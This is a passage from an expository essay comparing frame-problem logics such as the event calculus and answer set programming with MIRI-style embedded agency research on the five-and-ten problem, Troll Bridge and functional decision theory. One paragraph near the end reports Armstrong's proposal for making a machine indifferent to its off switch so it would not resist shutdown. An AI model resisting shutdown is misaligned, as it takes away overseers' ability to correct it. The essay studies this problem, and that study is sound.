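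Kowalski and Sergot used negation as failure for "not". Shanahan also developed versions in classical logic with circumscription, where it matters whether the axioms are combined before or after minimization. If we combine them all first, then minimize Initiates, Terminates and Happens while letting HoldsAt vary, the anomalous model comes back. In it, the sneeze terminates Loaded, but a shot at time 2 no longer terminates Alive, so neither its list of terminations nor the intended model's contains the other. Shanahan instead circumscribed the statements about effects and the list of events separately, before adding the general rules about what holds. Without those rules, assuming that the sneeze unloads the gun does not save Fred, so minimization rules out that effect. PMON avoids the anomalous model in much the same way.

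Golog serves a different purpose, which is to control an agent. Hector Levesque, Reiter and three colleagues published it in 1997. Its basic steps are actions that the programmer describes with successor state axioms, and it combines them with tests, loops and open choices. A rather grim Golog program might be

while Alive do (if Loaded then Shoot else Load)

If Fred is alive and the gun is unloaded, the interpreter chooses Load. It then infers from the axioms that the gun is loaded, chooses Shoot, infers that Fred is dead, and stops. The programmer never writes code to keep track of Fred or the gun. Where a program leaves a choice open, the interpreter looks for an option that lets the whole program finish. In 1997 Golog planned tours for RHINO, a robot that guided visitors around a museum in Bonn.

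### What people have used them for

The RCS Advisor, the Space Shuttle program mentioned earlier, came from Texas Tech University and United Space Alliance, the company that ran Shuttle operations for NASA. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, prints one of its rules. In the notation used here, it reads

Holds(Value(w, x), t₁) ← Next(t, t₁), Signal(x), Wire(w), Holds(Value(w, x), t), not ¬Holds(Value(w, x), t₁)

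If wire w carries signal x at one moment, it still carries x at the next moment unless the program supports the opposite. The same rule keeps the gun loaded in the Yale shooting problem.

The builders could have generated explanation closure axioms and used a satisfiability solver, but Lifschitz explains that indirect effects made this approach less suitable. When an astronaut flips a switch, the only direct effect is that the switch changes position. Everything else follows from rules about the device, which are easier to combine with inertia defaults than with closure axioms. A spacecraft also suits any such method because engineers know its parts and how they connect.

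Marek and colleagues list further uses of answer set programming in molecular biology, product configuration, music composition and the repair of web services. Balduccini, who had worked on the Shuttle program, reported in 2011 on combining answer set programming with constraint solving for industrial-size scheduling problems. The causal theories behind language C have their own software. Ferraris, Lee and colleagues (2011) report that other groups have used this software for high-level reasoning in a team of robots, for specifying computational societies with norms, and for analysing business processes in which only certain people may authorize a step.

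The event calculus suits monitoring because a log of events is already a list of Happens statements. Alexander Artikis, Sergot and Georgios Paliouras adapted it for monitoring in a system called RTEC, which computes the intervals during which a fluent holds and discards events from before a chosen time window. Researchers have applied RTEC to the position reports that ships transmit.

More recently, researchers have used language models to write the logical description and a solver to do the inference. In 2025 Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee published one such method, LLM+AL, in which the model writes the description in an action language. They found that with fairly small human corrections it consistently reached correct answers on complex problems about actions, whereas language models alone did not improve even with human feedback. Their comparison used models available in 2024, and later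 models plan much better without a solver, as the blocks-world results show. A solver also cannot repair a faulty description. If the language model omits the fact that a shot empties the gun, the solver will infer from that description that the gun can fire again.

### How much these methods owe to the puzzles

The event calculus originated independently of the puzzles. Kowalski and Sergot developed it for other uses, mainly updating databases and understanding narratives, and published it in the same year that Hanks and McDermott presented the shooting problem. The problem became relevant when Shanahan replaced negation as failure with circumscription. It was then a real test, because the most obvious way of minimizing fails to solve it.

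Stable models also came from work on Prolog. Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, describes how several people arrived at the idea in 1987 and 1988 while trying to explain negation in that language. One was the philosopher Kit Fine, who called such models felicitous because they embody a "happy hypothesis", a guess that confirms itself. The 1988 paper by Gelfond and Lifschitz cites McCarthy's work on abnormality but nothing on the shooting problem. This omission is weak evidence that the problem had no influence, since the paper has only 15 references and Gelfond wrote about the problem in the same period. The independent discoveries are better evidence that Prolog alone was enough to suggest the idea.

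Research on Prolog also had a toy example, a two-player game in which a position is winning if some move leads from it to a position that is not winning. This rule defines "winning" in terms of "not winning". Lifschitz uses it in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* to show why the leading account of negation in 1986 was too narrow. The rule has no interpretation under that account, but it does under the stable model semantics.

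The puzzles contributed little to the speed of solvers. Marek and colleagues recall that around 1990 researchers still worked through small examples by hand. They consider these examples suitable for understanding patterns of reasoning, but "simply too easy" to show how well an algorithm would perform. The field lacked test problems whose difficulty researchers could control.

The shooting problem may have held the field back in one respect, by casting doubt on Reiter's inertia default. Prolog systems with negation as failure already existed in 1980 and could have run simple versions of that rule, but nobody thought to use them this way. Because that oversight was the obstacle, we cannot tell how much sooner the rule would have regained acceptance without the shooting problem.

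The toy puzzles most clearly influenced explicit causal laws. Lifschitz and Haugh introduced causes in direct response to the shooting story, and McCain and Turner compared their theory with its rivals on examples such as the walking turkey. Language C builds on McCain and Turner's later work, so the toy puzzles indirectly influenced the applications to robots and business processes that Ferraris and colleagues mention. Language A comes more from planning. Gelfond and Lifschitz describe it as essentially a fragment of Pednault's extension of STRIPS. Golog has a weaker connection to the puzzles through its successor state axioms, which draw on explanation closure, an approach Lifschitz counts among the responses to the shooting problem.

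The inertia rules in answer set programming handle the Yale shooting story correctly, and the story is now mostly a teaching example for them. Two programs from New Mexico State University, both titled *The Yale shooting problem*, let students run the story with and without inertia and compare the results.

Puzzles have a limited place in Gelfond's account of how he judged these languages. He wanted a language with a clear intuitive meaning and simple mathematics that could express many kinds of knowledge and solve many computational problems. He graded the original stable models B for clarity, A for elegance, C− for expressiveness and "incomplete" for computational problems. Adding the second kind of negation and a form of "or" improved the third grade, but showing that the language could solve real problems took, in his words, "much time and effort". His method starts with a faithful model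 of a basic notion, then uses it to build small experimental systems before moving on to practical software. A story like Fred's can reveal a fault at the first stage, but Gelfond relied on working systems to judge the other two.

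## Puzzles about agents that are part of their world

Researchers who study how an agent could reason about itself also work largely with toy puzzles. Several have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and much of the debate takes place in technical reports and online forums. Their puzzles include one about two banknotes, one about a bridge and one about a blackmailer. In these puzzles, as in the Yale shooting problem, a formal reasoner reaches a conclusion that most people find absurd.

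### What makes an agent embedded

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold all of it in his head. An embedded agent like Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

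Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. They treat the outcome as a function of the action, and the agent chooses the action with the best outcome. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this under uncertainty by considering every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

Alexei can compare two moves because the game has an outcome for each. Emmy's choice is one more fact about her world, and she takes only one action. If she knows her own program, she may be able to work out which action that is, and she then has to evaluate actions she knows she won't take. A common method is to calculate the probability of an outcome B given an action A:

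P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If an agent is certain that she will not do A, the conditional probability of any outcome given A is 0/0, which is undefined. Classical logic doesn't help, because an implication with a false premise is true. If she does not do A, then "if I do A, I get nothing" and "if I do A, I get a million" are both true.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The rule of this world is that U equals A. The agent knows the rule and its own program, which in Demski and Garrabrant's version works like this:

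1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form (A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y), where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take $5.
3. Otherwise, take $10.

We would expect the agent to find no such proof and take $10. But if it searches for long enough, it takes $5. Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

and suppose that P has a proof the agent can find. The agent then finds it, or another proof in which x is greater than y, and takes $5. It ends up with $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take $10, so the second half is an implication with a false premise and is also true. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

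This does not yet establish that P is provable. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, supplies the missing step. Write □P for "P is provable" in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

If arithmetic proves that a proof of P would make P true, then arithmetic proves P. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "□L → P". Arithmetic can express such sentences.
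2. Suppose L is provable. Then "□L → P" is provable. So is □L, because arithmetic can check proofs. Together they yield P, so P is provable. Hence □L → □P.
3. We assumed □P → P, so □L → P.
4. But "□L → P" is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3, P follows.

The agent can reproduce the argument about the banknotes in its own logic, so it proves P and takes the $5. It rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Searching longer does not help, because the flawed proof exists and the search can find it. The result also does not require unlimited computing power, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

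The post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the program to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This makes it easier to see that the program is wrong to treat a proof that the agent will do something as a reason to do it.

### Acting against the proof

The program treats the two banknotes differently, since $10 is only its default. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that searches for proofs of what both actions yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the action that yields more according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world the shortest proof is the correct one, and the agent takes $10. But if we replace the world's rule with a long calculation that provably gives the same result, a correct proof has to include that calculation, while the self-fulfilling proof hardly gets longer. The agent may then find the self-fulfilling proof first.

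Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action avoids the division by zero, but its expectations can still be unreasonable. In one example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because its circuits would then be damaged. If it goes left for that reason, it chooses without comparing the paths themselves.

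Another repair, the chicken rule, makes the agent immediately take any action that it proves it will not take. Suppose it proves that it will not take the $10. It then takes the $10, and its logic can prove this from the program, which contradicts the first proof. If the logic is consistent, the agent therefore cannot prove that it will not take the $10. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* proves that an agent with this rule never has to use it, assuming that arithmetic remains consistent when we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent.

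The rule blocks the self-fulfilling argument at the step where the agent takes $5. That step would require a proof that the agent does not take $10, and under the rule, such a proof would make the agent take the $10.

### Agents defined by what is provable

Researchers then replaced time-limited programs with agents defined directly in terms of what is provable. Provability logic, which has rules for the symbol □ and includes Löb's theorem, made these agents easier to analyse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks every action and takes the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this outcome" is provable in arithmetic.

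With the two banknotes, the agent starts its search with the outcome $10, and "A = 10 → U = 10" is provable. Because taking $5 yields $5, a proof of "A = 5 → U = 10" would amount to a proof that the agent does not take $5. If the agent found that proof first, it would take $5, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The order of the search therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule, and the agent takes $10.

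Soares and Fallenstein tested this procedure on a program other than itself. The program can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but it is written to always output Low. It can be proved in arithmetic that the program does not output Med, so "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is also provable, and the procedure may recommend Med instead of High. The earlier protection does not apply here because it depended on the agent analysing its own choice.

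Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers programs that read each other's code before playing. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it defects if its opponent's code has even one extra space. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem that proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of the theorem to prove the same result for a program that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length.

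### Troll Bridge

The post *Troll Bridge* presents a puzzle, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, for agents that already handle the banknotes correctly. An agent can cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, that means the agent's logic is inconsistent. A safe crossing yields 10, an explosion yields −10 and staying away yields 0. The agent acts on the best outcome it can prove, and its logic contains this argument:

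1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. Its logic then implies two different payoffs for a crossing that takes place, so the logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.

So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and the agent stays away.

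Staying away is defensible, because the agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But according to the post, the agent's reasoning is flawed, because the agent should be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain that the bridge would explode.

In a second version, the decision itself looks wrong. This agent estimates probabilities and weighs risks, and it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose again that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. It would then never cross for the payoff, so if it crosses, it must be following the rule, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10. Because the agent treats the explosion as certain, it would not cross even if the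 explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and it thought its logic almost certainly consistent.

Random exploration, another way to stop an agent from predicting itself, does not help here if the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski and Garrabrant give another reason to doubt it, using the example of an applicant for a security guard job. An applicant who steals once at random may get away with it because the interviewer could not have predicted the theft, but would be wrong to infer that stealing regularly would be beneficial.

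Garrabrant suggested that the lengths of proofs could determine what would follow from an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this suggestion with an earlier, mathematical form of the puzzle. An agent may take the $5 if it lacks the chicken rule, but adding the rule may make it refuse to cross a safe bridge.

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent by restating its reasoning so that it sounded sane: if I crossed, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. The reply compared this to choosing a chess move. A player has to work out where a move leads before deciding whether it is foolish, and one who assumes that making it would be a sign of madness may avoid it only because of that assumption. This is a good objection to the reasoning, but it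 does not show that a proof-based agent should cross. *Troll Bridge* itself allows that the puzzle may be too hard.

### From causal to functional decision theory

A second series of puzzles concerns which facts an agent should treat as depending on its choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Soares and Fallenstein test it on an artificial investor that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent and knows whether there is a scandal, demands $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying means that there is no scandal, so the evidential agent pays, even though paying does not prevent scandals. An agent that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average, and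 one that always pays loses $100.2 million.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends refusing. It does poorly when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Neither copy's action causes the other's. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 2p + 1. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

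In another case, a researcher who has the agent's code can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if the agent is going to pay. The causal agent pays after the release because paying costs less than the damage, so the researcher releases the virus.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes two changes. The first is to choose a policy for all possible observations before taking any of them into account. An agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus. But if the researcher predicts from a copy of the agent's original code, nothing the agent does now can causally affect that prediction. The second change deals with this by treating the choice as the output of an algorithm, which is the same wherever that algorithm runs:

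| Case | Causal | Causal, choosing policies | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Virus, prediction from current code | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Virus, prediction from original code | pays | pays | refuses |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the second idea into functional decision theory, which they presented in 2017. An agent following this theory chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best result, given that other copies or predictors may compute the same function. The agent is meant to cooperate with the copy without paying the researcher who exploits the scandal.

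Soares and Fallenstein argued that the copy in such cases need not be exact, in reply to the common objection that nobody meets an exact copy. If the opponent matches the agent's action 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the actions match more than 75% of the time. This answers the objection about rarity, but defenders of causal decision theory reject the calculation because it treats the opponent's action as if it depended on the agent's.

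Updateless agents have puzzles of their own. In a game Vladimir Slepnev described, a human and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars only if the numbers add up to 10 or less. The human knows that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so its greater predictive power leaves it worse off. A more basic gap is that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm had a different output from the one it actually has. The five-and-ten problem involves the same difficulty.

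### Starting from a general criterion

Other researchers state what any good reasoner must achieve, then look for one that provably achieves it. In 2016 Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and two colleagues did this for uncertainty about mathematics. Their reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it finds proofs. We can treat each probability as the price of a bet on the sentence. The reasoner satisfies their criterion, called logical induction, if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The researchers also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion.

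The criterion concerns beliefs and does not settle how to act on them. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent using logical induction may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, until it finds the self-fulfilling proof and stops crossing. The post leaves out the proof of this claim.

Infra-Bayesianism, developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses the problem that an embedded agent is too small to describe its world completely. A hypothesis here is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some matters open. Let K(a) be the set of distributions that a hypothesis allows after action a, and let g(a) be the lowest average reward in that set. The agent's regret after T rounds is

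T × max g(a) − expected total reward

where the maximum is over all actions. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the best guarantee. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) derives upper bounds on regret for a particular algorithm, as well as lower bounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that promise something about one recommended action in each state and allow anything at all to follow the others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to agents that learn from rewards. A bandit problem has a fixed list of actions and no program for the agent to inspect, so bounds for such problems do not cover reasoning like that in the five-and-ten problem.

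Recent formal work has also tried to place AIXI inside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct method, predicting the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence. They proved that it can fail in a world where the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the predictions never settle on this rule. These sequences come from an imagined adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose one. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment of the kind they consider, whatever actions it takes.

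Agents that predict each other need hypotheses that include agents like themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains the best responses to its own members. It uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that programs can query about their own behaviour. An ordinary predictor fails if a program queries it about the program's next action and then does the opposite, but a reflective oracle can avoid the contradiction by answering at random. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the environment instead, and defines an embedded agent as an automaton that a larger computation simulates.

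*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that assign probabilities to whole universes, including themselves, and so predict their own actions too. If an agent initially gives the true universe positive probability, its predictions converge to the truth. When several such agents interact, each one's behaviour approaches a best response to its own beliefs. Two copies can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats its own cooperation as evidence about what the other will do. The same evidential reasoning leads an agent to pay the researcher in the scandal case, and the convergence theorem does not resolve that objection.

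Meulemans and colleagues also proved that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs that make that policy the agent's best response. For example, an agent might believe that taking the $10 is a sign of living in a terrible universe. It would then keep taking the $5 and never see evidence against this belief. Convergence applies only to what the agent observes, so it does not correct beliefs about actions the agent never takes. Random exploration could correct them, but it might also disable the agent. The standard definition of optimal behaviour does not rule out disabling the agent, since every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

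## How far the comparison with frame problem research holds

The history of the frame problem suggests a reason to distrust the proposals of embedded agency research. Nobody seems to have made the comparison in print, so the argument below is new and no named critic holds it in this form:

1. In research on the frame problem, passing the known puzzles did not show that a logic was correct.
2. Research on embedded agency selects its proposals largely by puzzles.
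3. It has no agreed definition of the right answer that is independent of those proposals.
4. Its accepted proposals therefore deserve little confidence.

### An unintended reading in both fields

In the shooting problem, the axioms have a minimal model in which the gun comes unloaded during the wait. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent proves that if it takes the $10 it gets nothing, a statement that is true only because it takes the $5. Both outcomes are unintended but consistent with everything the authors wrote down.

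Both faults come from using the ordinary logical "if" for a relation that has a direction. In the shooting problem the relation goes from cause to effect, and in the five-and-ten problem it goes from a choice to what would follow from it.

The repairs are also similar, in that a repair that works for one puzzle can fail on another. Chronological minimization gave the right answer about Fred but the wrong one about the stolen car. The chicken rule gives the right answer about the banknotes, but an agent that follows it may refuse to cross a safe bridge.

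The newer fault is harder to notice than the older one. The logics of 1986 did not settle whether Fred dies, so a sceptical reasoner could see that they had not answered the question. The agent with the banknotes has a valid proof and a definite decision, and nothing in its reasoning indicates a mistake.

### What passing a puzzle was worth

The stolen car problem shows that a logic could pass the shooting test and still be incorrect. Lin and Kartha later proved that several methods that had passed were correct for specific classes of problems, though others, such as Morris's default, turned out to be unsound.

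In 1997 Geffner wrote in ETAI that the solutions to the most basic problems were limited, but that researchers had come to understand why they worked. The puzzles had not revealed these limits. If agency research is similar, a proposal that has passed only puzzles works in some unknown range of cases. That is a reason not to rely on it in a new case, but it doesn't show that the proposal is probably wrong, so the argument's conclusion is too strong.

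### Puzzles and theorems in agency research

In decision theory, agency researchers do use puzzles to choose between theories. Soares and Fallenstein reject evidential decision theory because it pays the researcher in the scandal case, and causal decision theory because it pays once the virus is out. One of the results that Soares lists as especially interesting in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) is a simple rule that earns more than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and more than evidential decision theory in medical versions of it.

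In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing $1,000. In a medical version, an action is a symptom of a disease but does not cause it, so avoiding the action does not help. Soares says the rule's merit is that it gives the answers he considers right in both puzzles.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes its choice of subjects similarly. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, it says it studies settings where traditional decision and probability theory "frequently break down", such as those with no sharp boundary between an agent and its environment.

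Work on uncertainty about mathematics proceeded differently. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, wrote that it began with a vague problem. Researchers turned parts of the problem into formal requirements, proved which ones they could or could not meet, and eventually found a way to meet many at once.

Soares describes two of the requirements. One is to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two statements that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other is to respect observed patterns. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should consider a distant digit equally likely to be 5 or 3, even though the digit is already determined. MIRI had a simple method for each requirement, but they did not combine. Attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, whose criterion covers every efficient trading strategy.

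MIRI also has a general result about programs that rewrite themselves. By one of Gödel's theorems, a sufficiently strong, consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency. A program that installs only updates it has proved safe therefore has trouble proving the safety of a new version that reasons in the same logic. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a mathematical assumption that gets stronger as a number n increases. Under it, a program could in principle approve a successor that approves another, and so on for n generations. They implemented the logical part in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer.

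Agency research therefore uses puzzles to choose between theories in decision theory, but much less elsewhere. The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents and the convergence theorem for agents that predict themselves, all published since 2024, cover whole classes of environments. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, was still recruiting in January 2026, when she posted a call on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* for people who want her as a mentor.

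### What outside reviewers thought of the theorems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, commissioned reviews to help decide whether to fund MIRI. MIRI chose five recent results for review. Four concerned uncertainty about logical statements and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's, so the reviews did not cover the decision puzzles.

The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the research's potential particularly tentative.

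One of the papers covered in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) defined inductive coherence, a property of methods that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and gave an algorithm that has it. A reviewer saw no reason why this property was the right one to aim for, and pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. A running time of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, means about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. Soares replied that the existing ideal methods could not be computed at all, so a slow algorithm was progress.

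Another reviewer objected that the property concerns only what a reasoner eventually does. A reasoner that has it can temporarily be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct this with more computing time. By contrast, the correctness theorems for logics of action apply exactly to each finite story in their class and don't rely on answers improving over time.

The reviewer's doubt about the right property also applies to the older theorems, because even an absurd theory can meet Lin's definition of completeness.

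Logical induction got a better review. Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers did not assess it in 2016 because its discoverers had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives a very positive review of it by a respected machine learning researcher as one of the main reasons for renewing and increasing the grant. That review is one person's opinion, but it supports Soares's claim that the weaker papers were mainly interesting as steps towards a better result.

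### Who decides the right answer

Almost everyone in the 1986 dispute agreed that Fred should die. Benchmark lists included some problems with no settled answer, such as whether George the marine chaplain drinks beer, but researchers could set these aside. In decision theory, people disagree about the central cases.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, many decision theorists, including Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce, think it rational to defect against an exact copy of oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Others, including Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, think it rational to cooperate because the two actions are bound to match.

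The disagreement is sharper in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Someone who can see the million dollars gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, argues that taking both boxes is rational, although most people who do so leave with only $1,000 because the predictor predicted their choice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the same figures that taking one box is rational, since people who behave that way end up richer.

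A variation on the shooting story shows where functional and causal decision theory disagree. Suppose a reliable predictor empties the gun during the wait whenever a shot will follow. If someone then shoots, everyone can agree that Fred survives, so the anomalous model from the original problem is now the intended one. The theories disagree when the person holding the gun asks whether it is safe to fire. Functional decision theory treats the gun's condition as depending on the decision, because the predictor worked out that decision in advance, while causal decision theory treats the gun as already loaded or unloaded, whatever the person decides.

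Causal decision theory separates actions from observations by a method of Pearl's, in which we take a diagram of causes, remove every arrow that leads into the action, set the action by hand, and calculate its effects. Geffner and Pearl had drawn the same distinction in explaining why the shot should not change what we believe about the wait. The distinction raises no difficulty in the original story, because nothing before the shot depends on a prediction of it. In the new story, removing the arrows also removes the link between the person's decision and the gun, and the dispute is over whether that link should count.

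Some of this disagreement may come from asking two questions at once: which choice leaves a person better off given what is already in the boxes (taking both), and which policy leaves people better off if a reliable predictor knows their policies (taking one). *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the unusual recommendations as something like cooperating with one's past self, and argues that this makes them easier to accept. Soares and Fallenstein come close to the same distinction when they accept that we should make an agent defect if we could rewrite it after it has been copied, but deny that we should write it that way before the copying.

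Separating the questions still leaves the definition missing. For the shooting story, a table of 12 entries lists what each action does in each state, and any logic can be tested against it. For the banknotes, the table has two entries, $5 for taking $5 and $10 for taking $10. People agree on it because they look at the puzzle from outside. An embedded agent would have to derive the table from a description of the world that includes its own program, and nobody has a general rule for doing that. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the required theory of what would happen "does not yet exist".

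The argument from history is therefore strongest here. Even the agreed verdict about the banknotes comes without a general definition, and the verdicts that favour functional decision theory over its rivals are disputed. A critic who rejects those verdicts will not count them in the theory's favour.

### Puzzles meant to expose confusion

Many researchers say they use puzzles for something other than certifying proposals, which is the use the argument has assumed so far. Demski and Garrabrant call their paper an "informal survey of obstacles" and don't claim to have overcome them. Soares compares the failures of formal reasoners to symptoms. Each is often easy to treat in isolation, but researchers study it to find its cause.

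In comments that Soares reprints, Yudkowsky says progress mainly looks like greater conceptual clarity. His example is Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making a machine with an off switch indifferent to whether anyone switches it off, so that it would have no reason to resist. The proposal failed, but Yudkowsky counts it as progress because people who know how it failed can see that the problem is open.

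Like the five-and-ten problem, the Yale shooting problem was meant as a counterexample. Hanks and McDermott showed with it that several existing logics did not give the conclusions people expected. One counterexample can refute the claim that a method always works, but solving puzzles, however many, does not prove it. The history of the frame problem therefore casts doubt on solved puzzles as evidence that a method works, but it gives no reason to doubt the five-and-ten problem as a refutation of the program it describes.

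This defence fits *Embedded Agency* better than *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which also uses the puzzles to argue for policy selection and for treating choices as outputs of an algorithm. Someone who cites the virus case in favour of updateless decision theory is using it as a test that the theory passes, and the argument from history applies to that use.

Refutations can also do harm, as the long neglect of Reiter's inertia default showed. In the 1997 debate in ETAI, Gelfond warned against publicly judging ideas before they have developed into theories, which he said could take much more than 25 years. Researchers proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 and functional decision theory in 2017, so by Gelfond's measure it is early to give up on either. But his warning applies equally to any unfinished idea, so it is not evidence that either theory will succeed.

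### The objection from trained neural networks

Another objection is that both bodies of theory may be irrelevant to how the strongest current AI systems behave, even if every theorem is correct and every verdict agrees. Those systems are neural networks that learn from data, and nobody writes frame axioms for them or gives them a proof search with a chicken rule.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among its advisers that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has passed, and deep learning has remained the dominant approach. One anonymized reviewer explained that they expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helps.

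Part of this objection is right. MIRI preferred systems with precisely specified decision algorithms, and thought an equation defining general intelligence was better for safety than impressive but poorly understood code. The field did not develop that way. Soares hoped basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first, but there is little sign that it has.

But Soares did not expect advanced AI to consist of theorem provers. He wrote that building practical systems out of them was "in no way the goal", and that researchers used logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims about what programs do. He also argued that if a system's rules of thumb approximate a method that does not work, they probably will not work well either. This is plausible but hard to test, because applying it to a trained network requires knowing which method the network approximates,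 and it might approximate none of those that fail on the puzzles.

A concept can guide the evaluation of a system that does not implement it. Language models contain no default logic, but a test based on default rules showed that GPT-5.1 failed to withdraw defeated conclusions. Gemini 3 Pro is not a partial-order planner, but it found shortest plans less often when two goal blocks started in the same tower, as they do in the Sussman anomaly. The tests' designers knew what to vary because earlier research had identified where this kind of reasoning goes wrong.

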